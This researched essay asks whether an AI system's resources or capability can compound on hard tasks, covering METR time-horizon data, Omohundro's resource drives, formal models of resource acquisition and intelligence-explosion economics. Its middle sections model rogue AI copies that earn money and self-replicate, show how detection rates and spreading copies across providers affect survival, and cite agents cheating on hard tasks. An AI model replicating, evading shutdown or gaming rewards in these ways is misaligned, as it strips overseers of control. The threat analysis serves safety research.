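# Can an AI System's Resources or Capability Grow Geometrically on Hard Tasks, and How Would We Measure It?

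## What geometric growth means for an AI system

Geometric growth, also called exponential growth, is growth by a constant factor in each equal period of time. A savings account grows this way if the interest stays in it, because that interest then earns interest too. This process, in which past gains speed up further gains, is called compounding. An AI system working on a hard task might also compound its gains if the money, computing power, extra copies or better methods it has acquired help it acquire more. Whether any system does this, and how to measure it, are open questions, and the evidence is scattered across several fields.

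Compounding is easy to underrate early on. Suppose an AI system can do 1 percent of the work in a research project, and that share doubles every month. After four months it can do 16 percent, enough to make it a useful assistant, and less than three months later it can do all of it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that each doubling brings as much growth as the entire history before it. Anyone who judges the system at month four only by what it can do then, and ignores how fast that is changing, will badly underestimate what it can do at month seven.

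### Resources and capability

Most of the systems in question are agents, AI models that use tools and take many steps on their own to complete a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the nonprofit METR publishes its tests of AI models, describes an agent as a model plus a scaffold, a program that gives the model its tools and runs the loop of action and response.

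An agent's resources are the money, computing power, access to accounts and machines, and running copies it can use for a task. Its capability is what it can get done, which researchers usually measure with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Effective capability is what the system can achieve with the tools and spending it has, as opposed to what the bare model can achieve. Two copies of the same model have quite different effective capabilities if one has a few cents' worth of inference compute (computing power used to run a model, as opposed to training it) and the other has a thousand dollars' worth and a working compiler.

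An AI system's resources and capability can grow at different rates. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, multiplies three yearly trends: computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold, investment in hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". The paper leaves open how this growth affects capability. If each further step in capability takes ten times the effective compute of the last one, capability rises by one step a year, so it grows linearly while effective compute grows geometrically. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year.

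Effective capability can also rise while spending stays constant. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. An agent on a constant budget could afford four times as much of the same work each year, even if it earned nothing.

Capability, unlike money or chips, has no natural unit, so the claim that it is growing exponentially is incomplete unless it names a scale. Ord (2026) illustrates this with chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of winning. A program that gains 50 Elo points every year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33 every year, so the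 same progress is linear in Elo and geometric in odds.

### Four curves

A quantity grows linearly if it increases by the same amount each period, and geometrically if it is multiplied by the same factor each period. In geometric growth, the time the quantity takes to double, called its doubling time, stays the same. In super-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, in an S-shaped curve.

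Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth over a few years. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold in three years, while one that doubles every four months grows 512-fold.

If a quantity A grows at a rate proportional to itself, dA/dt = kA, it grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about 0.69/k. Logistic growth subtracts a term that slows this growth, giving dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. When A is at a hundredth of the ceiling, the subtracted term reduces growth by 1 percent, too little to notice. At half the ceiling it reduces growth by half, and at the ceiling growth stops.

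Every curve in the table starts at 1. The geometric curve doubles each period, the super-exponential curve's multiplier starts at 2 and rises by 0.1 each period, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 50.

| Period | Linear | Geometric | Super-exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 21.3 | 12.3 |
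| 5 | 6 | 32 | 51.0 | 19.8 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 127.5 | 28.3 |

At period 2, the values in the geometric, super-exponential and logistic columns are 4, 4.2 and 3.8, which are too close to tell apart given ordinary measurement error. By period 6, the largest value is more than four times the smallest.

A logarithmic chart helps somewhat in distinguishing geometric growth from other kinds. Equal vertical distances represent equal ratios, so going from 1 to 2 takes up as much height as going from 32 to 64. Geometric growth therefore appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. Super-exponential growth curves upward, while linear and logistic growth curve downward. With only a few noisy points, though, a slight curve is hard to tell from a straight line.

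Epidemiologists have studied how much that mistake distorts forecasts. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, simulated 500 outbreaks that grew slightly slower than exponentially, fitted an exponential to the first three generations of infection and used it to forecast the next three. The forecasts diverged from the simulated outbreaks within those three generations. In their equation, the growth rate is proportional to the number of cases raised to a power p. With their starting values, one case becomes about 163,000 after thirty days if p is 1 (exponential growth), and about 18,000 if p is 0.96. The ceiling of an S-curve is also hard to predict. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, reports that estimates of an outbreak's final size settled only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

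There is a similar dispute in AI over METR's time horizon (the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 percent). In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and put its turning point in June 2025. Their curve fit the data much more closely than METR's exponential, but they scored the fit on raw horizons, where the newest and largest values dominate, and on the same points they had fitted. They grant that data alone cannot rule out either shape. METR objects to such fits in general because, with only the left side of an S-curve to go on, tiny changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Later results have gone against an early plateau, at least for work that a computer can check. In its November 2026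 update, which used much longer tasks, METR found some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Part of Ge and colleagues' argument still holds despite that result. They treat capability as a product of separate technologies, each with its own S-curve, such as the basic language model and, later, the training that taught models to reason at length before answering. They prove that the product grows exponentially at first, grows more slowly each time a component levels off, and flattens after the last one does. If new components keep arriving, the product can look like a single exponential, so a straight line on a log chart may reflect a series of separate breakthroughs without any compounding.

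### Three processes behind similar curves

At least three processes can produce rising curves in AI, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

Growth within one run happens between when an agent starts a task and when it stops. The model stays the same, but the agent's resources can grow. It might earn money and rent more machines, start copies of itself, or write tools that speed up its later work. An agent that earned 10 percent a day on its funds and reinvested everything would double them in just over a week. Ord is sceptical about one narrow form of this growth, in which a fixed agent repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold. He thinks the agent might make some improvements but would very probably stall, because the scaffold is a tiny part of what makes an AI system good. His claim rests on argument rather than experiment, and it doesn't apply to an agent that gathers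 money or computing power.

Growth across model releases is the trend from each new model to the next, and it doesn't require any single system to grow. The trend would look the same if every model were frozen on the day of its release, because people design the successors and investors pay for them. In the figures from Genewein and colleagues, rising investment alone accounts for about 38 percent of the yearly growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties the trend even more closely to spending. OpenAI's research computing and the time horizon of its models both grew nearly exponentially from 2018 to 2025. In the paper's model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing, so if the growth of computing slowed by half, the growth of the horizon would too. The two trends don't prove that computing drives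 the horizon, but they make it hard to attribute growth across releases to a system using its own gains to grow further.

The third process is the loop in which AI improves AI. A model helps build its successor, which helps build the next, though people may still do nearly all the work. The loop's speed depends on its generation time, which is how long one full turn takes. Ord puts this at seconds for a better scaffold, months for better pretraining (the long first stage of a model's training) and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines.

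If this loop is strong, it should steepen the trend across releases, and the trend has steepened. METR estimates that benchmark progress at the AI company Anthropic has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, as reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but doesn't have decisive evidence. Much of what its staff saw had several plausible explanations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A large new investment would also produce a single shift from one straight line to a steeper one. Nor would a steady trend rule out a working loop, since the loop could be merely making up for new ideas becoming harder for people to find.

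### What makes a task hard

Compounding would matter most on hard tasks, and "hard" covers several properties that respond differently to extra resources.

Length is the most familiar measure of a task's difficulty. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. An agent that acquires more copies of itself will finish the mathematics problems faster, but it may gain very little speed on the debugging.

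The number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure of a task's length because repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead count the fewest actions needed to complete the task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under 200 dollars counts as eight actions, however many a particular agent takes.

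If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task because later steps depend on earlier ones, it completes t steps with probability p^t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this to derive the number of steps an agent can finish half the time, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p). That is about 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step, 138 at 99.5 percent, and 693 at 99.9 percent. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can finish, so capability measured by task length can double while accuracy on single steps rises by only half a percentage point.

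The formula assumes that the error rate is constant and that errors are never repaired, and neither is true of real models. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running sum. All but the smallest models almost always got the first step right, but without written reasoning, even the best of the models they first tested fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Its error rate rose over time, partly because seeing its own earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) tested models on phone apps and found that GPT-5 completed 44 percent of tasks needing up to five steps, 31 percent of those needing six to ten and 14 percent of longer ones. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, but every model in the test also did worse as tasks got longer.

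AI agents also struggle when feedback is weak. In the simulated survival world of *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered from explicit error messages, but they struggled to carry out chains of preparation when no error prompted them and tended to skip final steps that had no progress counter. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) similarly found that agents had trouble without clear feedback or when they had to seek out information. Newer models still have this weakness. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

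Tasks also differ in how much computing they need, and this does not track how hard each decision is. Runs of Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, can exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), although the individual choices are simple. An agent can fail such a task only because it lacks computing power, and more resources would help it directly. More resources may help much less where feedback is weak. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing would let current kinds of AI succeed in fields that lack a clean way to rate the quality of an answer.

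## Theory: why a hard task gives a system reason to gather and reinvest resources

An agent that lacks the resources for a hard task can spend some of what it has on acquiring more. Long before any AI system could do this, Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, whatever their task, will have "drives" to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. By a drive he means a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, and the word doesn't imply any feeling or urge.

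Omohundro's main example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It needs computing power to choose its moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has reason to acquire both. Nothing in the goal rules out breaking into computers or robbing banks. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the robot would also prefer to acquire things sooner, because it can use them for longer and get them before anyone else does. The same reasoning applies to better methods, because the robot has to discover a faster search algorithm only once to benefit in every later game.

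Under the same essay's rule for dividing resources, a rational system moves them between its parts until an extra unit would help its goal equally in each. If earning money counts as one of those parts, the robot has a reason to keep earning money and investing what it earns, as long as an extra hour of this improves its chess more than an extra hour spent on chess directly.

The argument assumes a system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, which is how Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes an intelligent system. He expects self-improving systems to come closer to this ideal because inconsistency wastes resources. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy, and others can take its money along the way. The pressure to become consistent may be weak for an agent that seldom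 meets anyone able to exploit it. Consistency also doesn't determine what the goal is, so an agent that cares a great deal about staying within its budget can be perfectly consistent and gather nothing.

### Minsky's machine and the real proof

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts a well-known illustration of the argument from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for proofs more efficiently. For this to happen, more computing has to make a proof more likely, and the machine must not already have enough. It also has to be able to take what it lacks, and to value nothing else enough to hold back.

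In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. The accounts of the work describe no seizure of resources. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. According to Alpöge's own account, in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he had the idea of combining two approaches and found the right setting for them, and Claude then went far ahead of him. His timeline of the advances that led to the proof covers less than six weeks.

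So the resources that one company supplied were enough for a task that had stood for extreme difficulty. Nobody outside the company knows whether much less would have sufficed, because Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing he used. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that the computing was central to the result and far beyond what an individual could buy. The model was unreleased, and a person prompted it patiently, as Häggström points out in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). A system in that position has little reason to gather more resources. The proof refutes the idea that such a goal must lead a system to seize resources, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do if left alone with a goal that its budget can't reach. In a sense, people had already done the gathering, since Anthropic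 had assembled enormous computing resources.

### A formal model of the motive

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. The model universe consists of separate regions, each in some state, and at every step the agent chooses an action for each region. Its resources determine which actions are available, and an action can use up resources, leave them intact or produce new ones. The agent scores each region's final state and follows the feasible plan with the highest total score. If a region's score is the same whatever happens there, the agent is indifferent to that region and can value it only for its resources.

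A "cheap lunch", in their terms, is a plan for one region that eventually returns the resources it borrows and yields extra. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return that energy. Suppose an agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle. Carrying it out can't lower the agent's score, so at least one optimal plan includes a resource-producing action in that region.

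That alone doesn't force the agent to act, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares define u as the best score the agent can reach in all the other regions without outside resources. If the resources from the cheap lunch would allow any score above u, every optimal plan includes a resource-producing action in the region. If the agent also cares about the region itself, but its scores for the region's possible states differ by at most Δu, it will still take resources there whenever they allow a score above u + Δu elsewhere.

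The paper uses this result to argue against the idea that a powerful AI would leave people alone because there is more energy and matter in space. In the model, even when resources are plentiful elsewhere, the agent leaves a region alone only if taking its resources would use up more than it gains, or if it cares enough about the region for its own sake. Similarly, the agent trades only while trade brings in more than force would.

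The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that they will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. Their agent is close to omniscient, because it always finds the best plan. They acknowledge that the model can't be used to predict when a system with limited foresight would begin to behave this way. The model also places the agent outside its universe, which makes it awkward to represent computing power that helps the agent think.

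The most useful part of the paper for the question of geometric growth is a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1. At each step it can burn one bit in each region, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy. Flipping a bit uses one unit. If a region is worthless to the agent and there are enough zeros to flip elsewhere, every optimal plan burns all of that region's bits, or all but one. The agent therefore has a strong motive to gather energy, but it gains at most one unit per region per step. Its resources grow linearly at best and stop growing when the bits run out. It also has no reason to hurry, because only the final state counts. A motive to gather resources therefore doesn't imply compounding, which also requires that the agent can use its gains to get more of whatever produced them.

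Critics doubt that even predicting a motive to gather resources is useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim as it applies to power, but thinks it may predict little, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. Whether a million dollars or a thousand processors for a month would give an agent more power depends on what the agent is trying to do. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and suspects that the concept is too vague to have made any real predictions. Both criticisms are weaker when the task is known, as in a search through possible proofs, where the agent can estimate how much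 an extra processor would help.

### The arithmetic of reinvestment

Suppose an agent begins with resources R₀ and reinvests everything it gains, so that its resources grow at a constant rate g. After time t it has R₀ multiplied by e^(gt). If the task requires R*, the time needed to get there is

t = ln(R*/R₀)/g.

When an agent reinvests, the time it needs grows with the logarithm of the requirement, so very large requirements take little extra time. It needs about ten doublings to reach 1,000 times its starting resources and about twenty to reach a million times, which takes about ten and twenty months if its resources double every month. An agent that doesn't reinvest, and only adds its starting amount each month, takes about 83 years to reach 1,000 times.

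The formula gives the time to acquire the resources but doesn't include the time to do the task. On a task where each further step in capability takes ten times as much computing, the agent must double its computing another 3.3 times for each step.

Copies of an AI system can be both a resource and the means of earning more of it. Suppose each copy earns $1,200 a month and costs $1,000 a month to run, leaving a surplus of $200. If a new copy costs $500 to set up, each copy's monthly surplus covers 40 percent of that cost. Reinvesting the surplus therefore makes the population grow 40 percent a month and double in about two months. At that rate, ten copies become about 570 in a year.

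Now suppose that companies and authorities find and shut down 30 percent of the copies each month. The monthly factor is 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98, and the population slowly shrinks. In general, if a copy earns e, costs c to run and s to set up, and a fraction d of copies is lost each month, the population changes by a factor of

(1 + (e − c)/s) × (1 − d)

every month, and it grows only if this factor is above 1. The table starts with 100 copies and varies only the share lost.

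| Copies shut down each month | Monthly factor | Doubling time | Copies after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 2.1 months | 5,669 |
| 10 percent | 1.26 | 3.0 months | 1,601 |
| 20 percent | 1.12 | 6.1 months | 390 |
| 30 percent | 0.98 | Never | 78 |

The system shrinks if it loses more than about 28.6 percent of its copies a month. Earnings matter just as much, because the profit is small compared with earnings and costs. If earnings fall by a twelfth, from $1,200 to $1,100, the profit halves, and so does the growth rate before losses. If they fall to $1,000, growth stops even if no copies are shut down.

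METR's 2024 rogue replication threat model describes a population of this kind, in which AI agents outside human control earn money, pay for computing and run more copies of themselves. The threat depends on whether e exceeds c by enough to outweigh d. Computing costs have since fallen, which helps the copies. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the $1,000 running cost would be $250 after a year, and if earnings held at $1,200, each copy could pay for almost two new ones a month. But earnings would probably fall too, because legitimate businesses could run similar models at similar cost, without having to hide, and undercut the copies.

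METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, assesses the risk of rogue deployments, where AI agents run without permission inside the companies that develop them. Copies in this setting wouldn't need to earn anything, because the company already pays for the machines. For them, c and s are close to zero, and growth depends on how much spare computing they can reach and how soon someone notices.

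80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* offers an explanation for why an agent would attempt this, one that doesn't depend on Omohundro's ideal of rationality. Training rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem, by whatever means, and one of those means is using more computing power. Another is cheating, which METR reports that agents often tried on its hardest tasks. If an agent can get the reward by faking a result, it has much less reason to spend months gathering resources for a real one.

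### What breaks compounding

A fixed budget most directly prevents an agent from reinvesting what it earns. An agent that manages a shop may make excellent profits, but if they go to the shop's owner and the agent gets the same computing allowance every month, its own resources don't grow. It can still find ways to use less computing, as we would expect from Omohundro's argument about efficiency. Those savings compound only if the agent can use them to find more savings, and they run out when little waste is left.

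Even if an agent can reinvest its earnings, its market may be too small to sustain growth. Suppose the copies' work is worth a total of $1.2 million a month. Up to 1,000 copies can earn $1,200 each, but 1,200 copies earn only $1,000 each, which just covers their running costs. A population that starts at ten copies and grows 40 percent a month passes 1,000 in about fourteen months and levels off soon afterwards, following an S-curve. For most of the first year, an observer could not detect this limit from the number of copies. Once the population levels off, it can grow again only if the copies find another kind of work.

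Competition has a similar effect, sometimes earlier. If anyone who runs the same model can earn 40 percent a month, others will run it too, lowering the price of the work and raising the price of computing until most of the profit is gone. Omohundro's argument about moving first implies that rivals can also strengthen an agent's motive to compound quickly, even as they reduce its return.

Detection does more damage than the table shows if it removes many copies at once. Copies that use the same payment account or cloud provider can all disappear on the same day. Suppose a population grows 40 percent a month but has a 5 percent chance each month of losing every copy. The average number of copies across many such populations still grows by a third every month, yet 71 percent of the populations are gone within two years. Omohundro expects systems to spread their copies over different places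 for this reason, which would raise the set-up cost and slow growth.

A short deadline can remove the reason to reinvest. Suppose an agent starts with R₀ machines that can either earn money for more machines or work on the task, and that the work done is proportional to the number of machines and the time they spend on it. If the agent reinvests for a time s, with its machines growing at a continuous rate g, and then works until the deadline T, the work done is proportional to R₀e^(gs)(T − s). This is largest when s = T − 1/g, so the agent should stop reinvesting when the time left equals 1/g, or about 1.44 doubling times. At 40 percent growth a month, that is about three months before the deadline. With a year available, it does best to reinvest for nine months and work for three, which gets about five times as much done as working from the start. If the task is due in three months or less,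 it should not reinvest at all.

The calculation also assumes that more work is always better, but many goals are bounded. In the formula for t, an agent that already has R* does not need to gather anything, which may describe Claude's position with the Riemann hypothesis. However, an agent that tries to make success as probable as possible could always use more computing to check its answer again. The economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956 that agents should instead "satisfice", meaning accept any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are not sure this would be safe, since one good-enough plan is to build a second agent that maximises.

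A system's goals can also include respecting limits, such as a budget or a ban on copying itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result implies that such a preference is reliable only if it outweighs everything the agent could gain by overriding it. The gain from compounding grows with the time available, so a preference strong enough to hold for a week-long task might fail on a year-long one. Omohundro had little faith in barriers around a system, because an intelligent system will treat them as problems to solve if its goals favour getting past them. He recommended giving such systems cooperative goals, backed by laws and enforcement like those that restrain people.

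## Theory: when AI that improves AI grows faster than exponentially

An agent that reinvests its earnings at a fixed rate of profit grows exponentially. If it invests in AI research instead, its growth rate can change. An improvement that lets the same machines run twice as many copies of the agent doubles the number of researchers working on the next improvement, which speeds up growth. But the next improvement may be harder to find, which would slow growth.

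Economists often describe a loop of this kind with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant. The exponent r is how strongly the level affects the speed. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so doublings take longer and longer if r is below 1, the same time if r is 1, and less and less time if r is above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

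| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long | 1,023 years | Linear |
| 0.5 | 41 percent longer | 75 years | Quadratic |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 29 percent shorter | 3.3 years | Super-exponential |
| 2 | Half as long | 2.0 years | Super-exponential |

When r is 2, the doublings take a year, six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into two years. A therefore becomes infinite at the two-year mark, and its curve approaches a vertical line (a vertical asymptote). The equation gives a vertical asymptote for every r above 1. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity would become infinite. The usual view is that some factor missing from the equation becomes dominant first, although the curve might fit well over a huge range of capability before that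 happens.

### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research in 1995 that many forecasters now apply to AI. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 52 percent faster. The exponent β, which is above 0, represents ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A reduces the growth rate the same researchers can achieve by 29 percent. With a constant number of human researchers, the growth rate in this model always falls. Jones attributed steady technological growth to continued population growth.

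Suppose now that AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then the computing power available, C, multiplied by how efficiently the software turns computing into labour, A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, this is the first equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is super-exponential when λ is greater than β.

The same condition can be written as λ/β > 1. This ratio is the returns to research effort, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the cumulative research put into it. Many forecasters also call this ratio r, but below, r always means the exponent, 1 + λ − β. The two are different numbers, though both exceed 1 under the same condition.

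If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, research labour must rise by 78 percent with each doubling of software efficiency to keep software growing at a constant rate. It rises by 100 percent, because twice the efficiency means twice the labour, so each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last. The returns are 1.2 and r is 1.1. If β is 0.75 instead, constant growth would require 138 percent more labour per doubling. Labour still only doubles, so each doubling takes about 11 percent longer than the last, with returns of 0.8 and an r of 0.85.

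If the first doubling takes a month, these small percentages lead to the following numbers of doublings.

| Time elapsed | β = 0.75 | β = 0.6 (exponential) | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.7 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 4.9 | 6 | 7.4 |
| 12 months | 8.1 | 12 | 23.5 |

The accelerating case reaches its asymptote just before month 15. Even the slowing case doubles eight times in a year, a 256-fold improvement.

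Exact exponential growth looks unlikely here because it requires λ to equal β. It could still happen if people added obstacles when progress seemed too fast and removed them when it seemed too slow. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare this to the COVID pandemic, when lockdowns and reopenings kept the virus's reproduction number near 1 for long periods in many countries.

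The model covers only efficiency. As an AI system becomes more efficient, it produces more research labour of the same quality, and Ord suggests calling the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound on a true intelligence explosion, since the system could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Estimates of returns to research effort

Returns to research effort are useful to forecasters because they can estimate them from the period when people did the research, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Forethought made this comparison for AI software, which it defines as everything that makes AI better except hardware, including algorithms, training data and scaffolds.

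Its best data come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by the number of authors publishing on both computer vision and deep learning, and estimated returns of 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

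The image-recognition figure excludes improvements made after the main training run and counts only efficiency, though new capabilities have probably mattered more. Forethought raised its best guess to between 1 and 4 to account for both, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing amounts of computing power for experiments. It put the chance of a self-accelerating software loop on fixed hardware at 30 to 60 percent.

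Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, made the adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | Estimated returns |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition data | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't exploit new, larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
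| Returns worsen by 2030 | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are judgement calls, and the answer depends on them. Without the doubling for capability in the second row, the same calculation gives about 0.6, and progress slows down. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress speeds up at about 60 percent. That figure follows almost directly from the range, because 58 percent of their distribution lies above 1.

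Their simulations give roughly a 60 percent chance that AI would make at least three years' worth of progress, measured at recent rates, in one year, and a 20 percent chance of at least ten years' worth. Most of the typical gain comes from an initial speed-up rather than from super-exponential growth. They assume that fully automated research would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They estimate that software has accounted for about half of AI progress, so a constant eightfold speed-up would yield four years' worth of progress in one. With every parameter at its median, the doubling time in their model starts at about 11 days and shortens by only 14 percent over the first eight doublings. After that it lengthens, because they assume that returns fall steadily as software approaches its limits.

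### The computing bottleneck

AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if a thousand times as many of them shared the same machines, each would get a thousandth as much. Growth in computing power may even explain much of the past progress that the estimates attribute to research effort. If so, the gains could stop once the amount of hardware stopped growing.

Davidson and Houlden include this in their model by replacing L in Jones's equation with L^α C^(1−α), where α is the share of research progress that comes from labour. The exponent r becomes 1 + λα − β. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, as in the accelerating case above, setting α = 0.5 lowers r to 0.8. Each doubling then takes 15 percent longer than the last, rather than 7 percent less time. Their median case still accelerates because they infer β from the estimated returns and get only 0.25.

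How easily labour can replace computing is therefore one of the main uncertainties. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough extra labour can always make up for missing computing, though the labour needed keeps rising as computing shrinks. They cite interviews from AI 2027, a scenario forecast, in which AI researchers guessed that with a tenth of their computing they would progress 40 percent more slowly. Davidson and Houlden's median values imply a 50 percent slowdown, so on this evidence their model doesn't overstate how well labour can replace computing. But they then apply the model to a far bigger change, in which AI replaces each researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour on the same hardware, and the model predicts a 15-fold speed-up.

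If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed amount of computing caps useful research. As labour grows, adding more eventually makes no difference, and r falls to 1 − β, which is always below 1.

Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If algorithms improved enough to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. In the equation, the supply of experiments would then grow with A, and so would the ceiling. AI researchers could also waste less computing by catching bugs before a run, stopping it as soon as the result was clear, and extrapolating from small models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing.

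This reply is strongest if small experiments remain informative. If useful experiments are always nearly as large as the leading models, better software may not increase how many can be run, because the leading models grow to use whatever computing is available. Forethought acknowledges this problem but does not resolve it.

Even with unlimited computing, there may be a limit to how many researchers a project can use. Jones's equation has no such limit. With λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress 4,000 times as fast, so a year's work takes about two hours. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find the improvements,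 install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

He proposes that research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results. Coordinated teams of AI agents are an example of that technology. If the technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

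Trammell argues that returns above 1 are not enough to establish an explosion on fixed hardware, though returns below 1 still rule one out. He expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share everything they find. That could allow a large one-off jump in how many of them can usefully work together. But they may also share blind spots, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

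### When computing grows too

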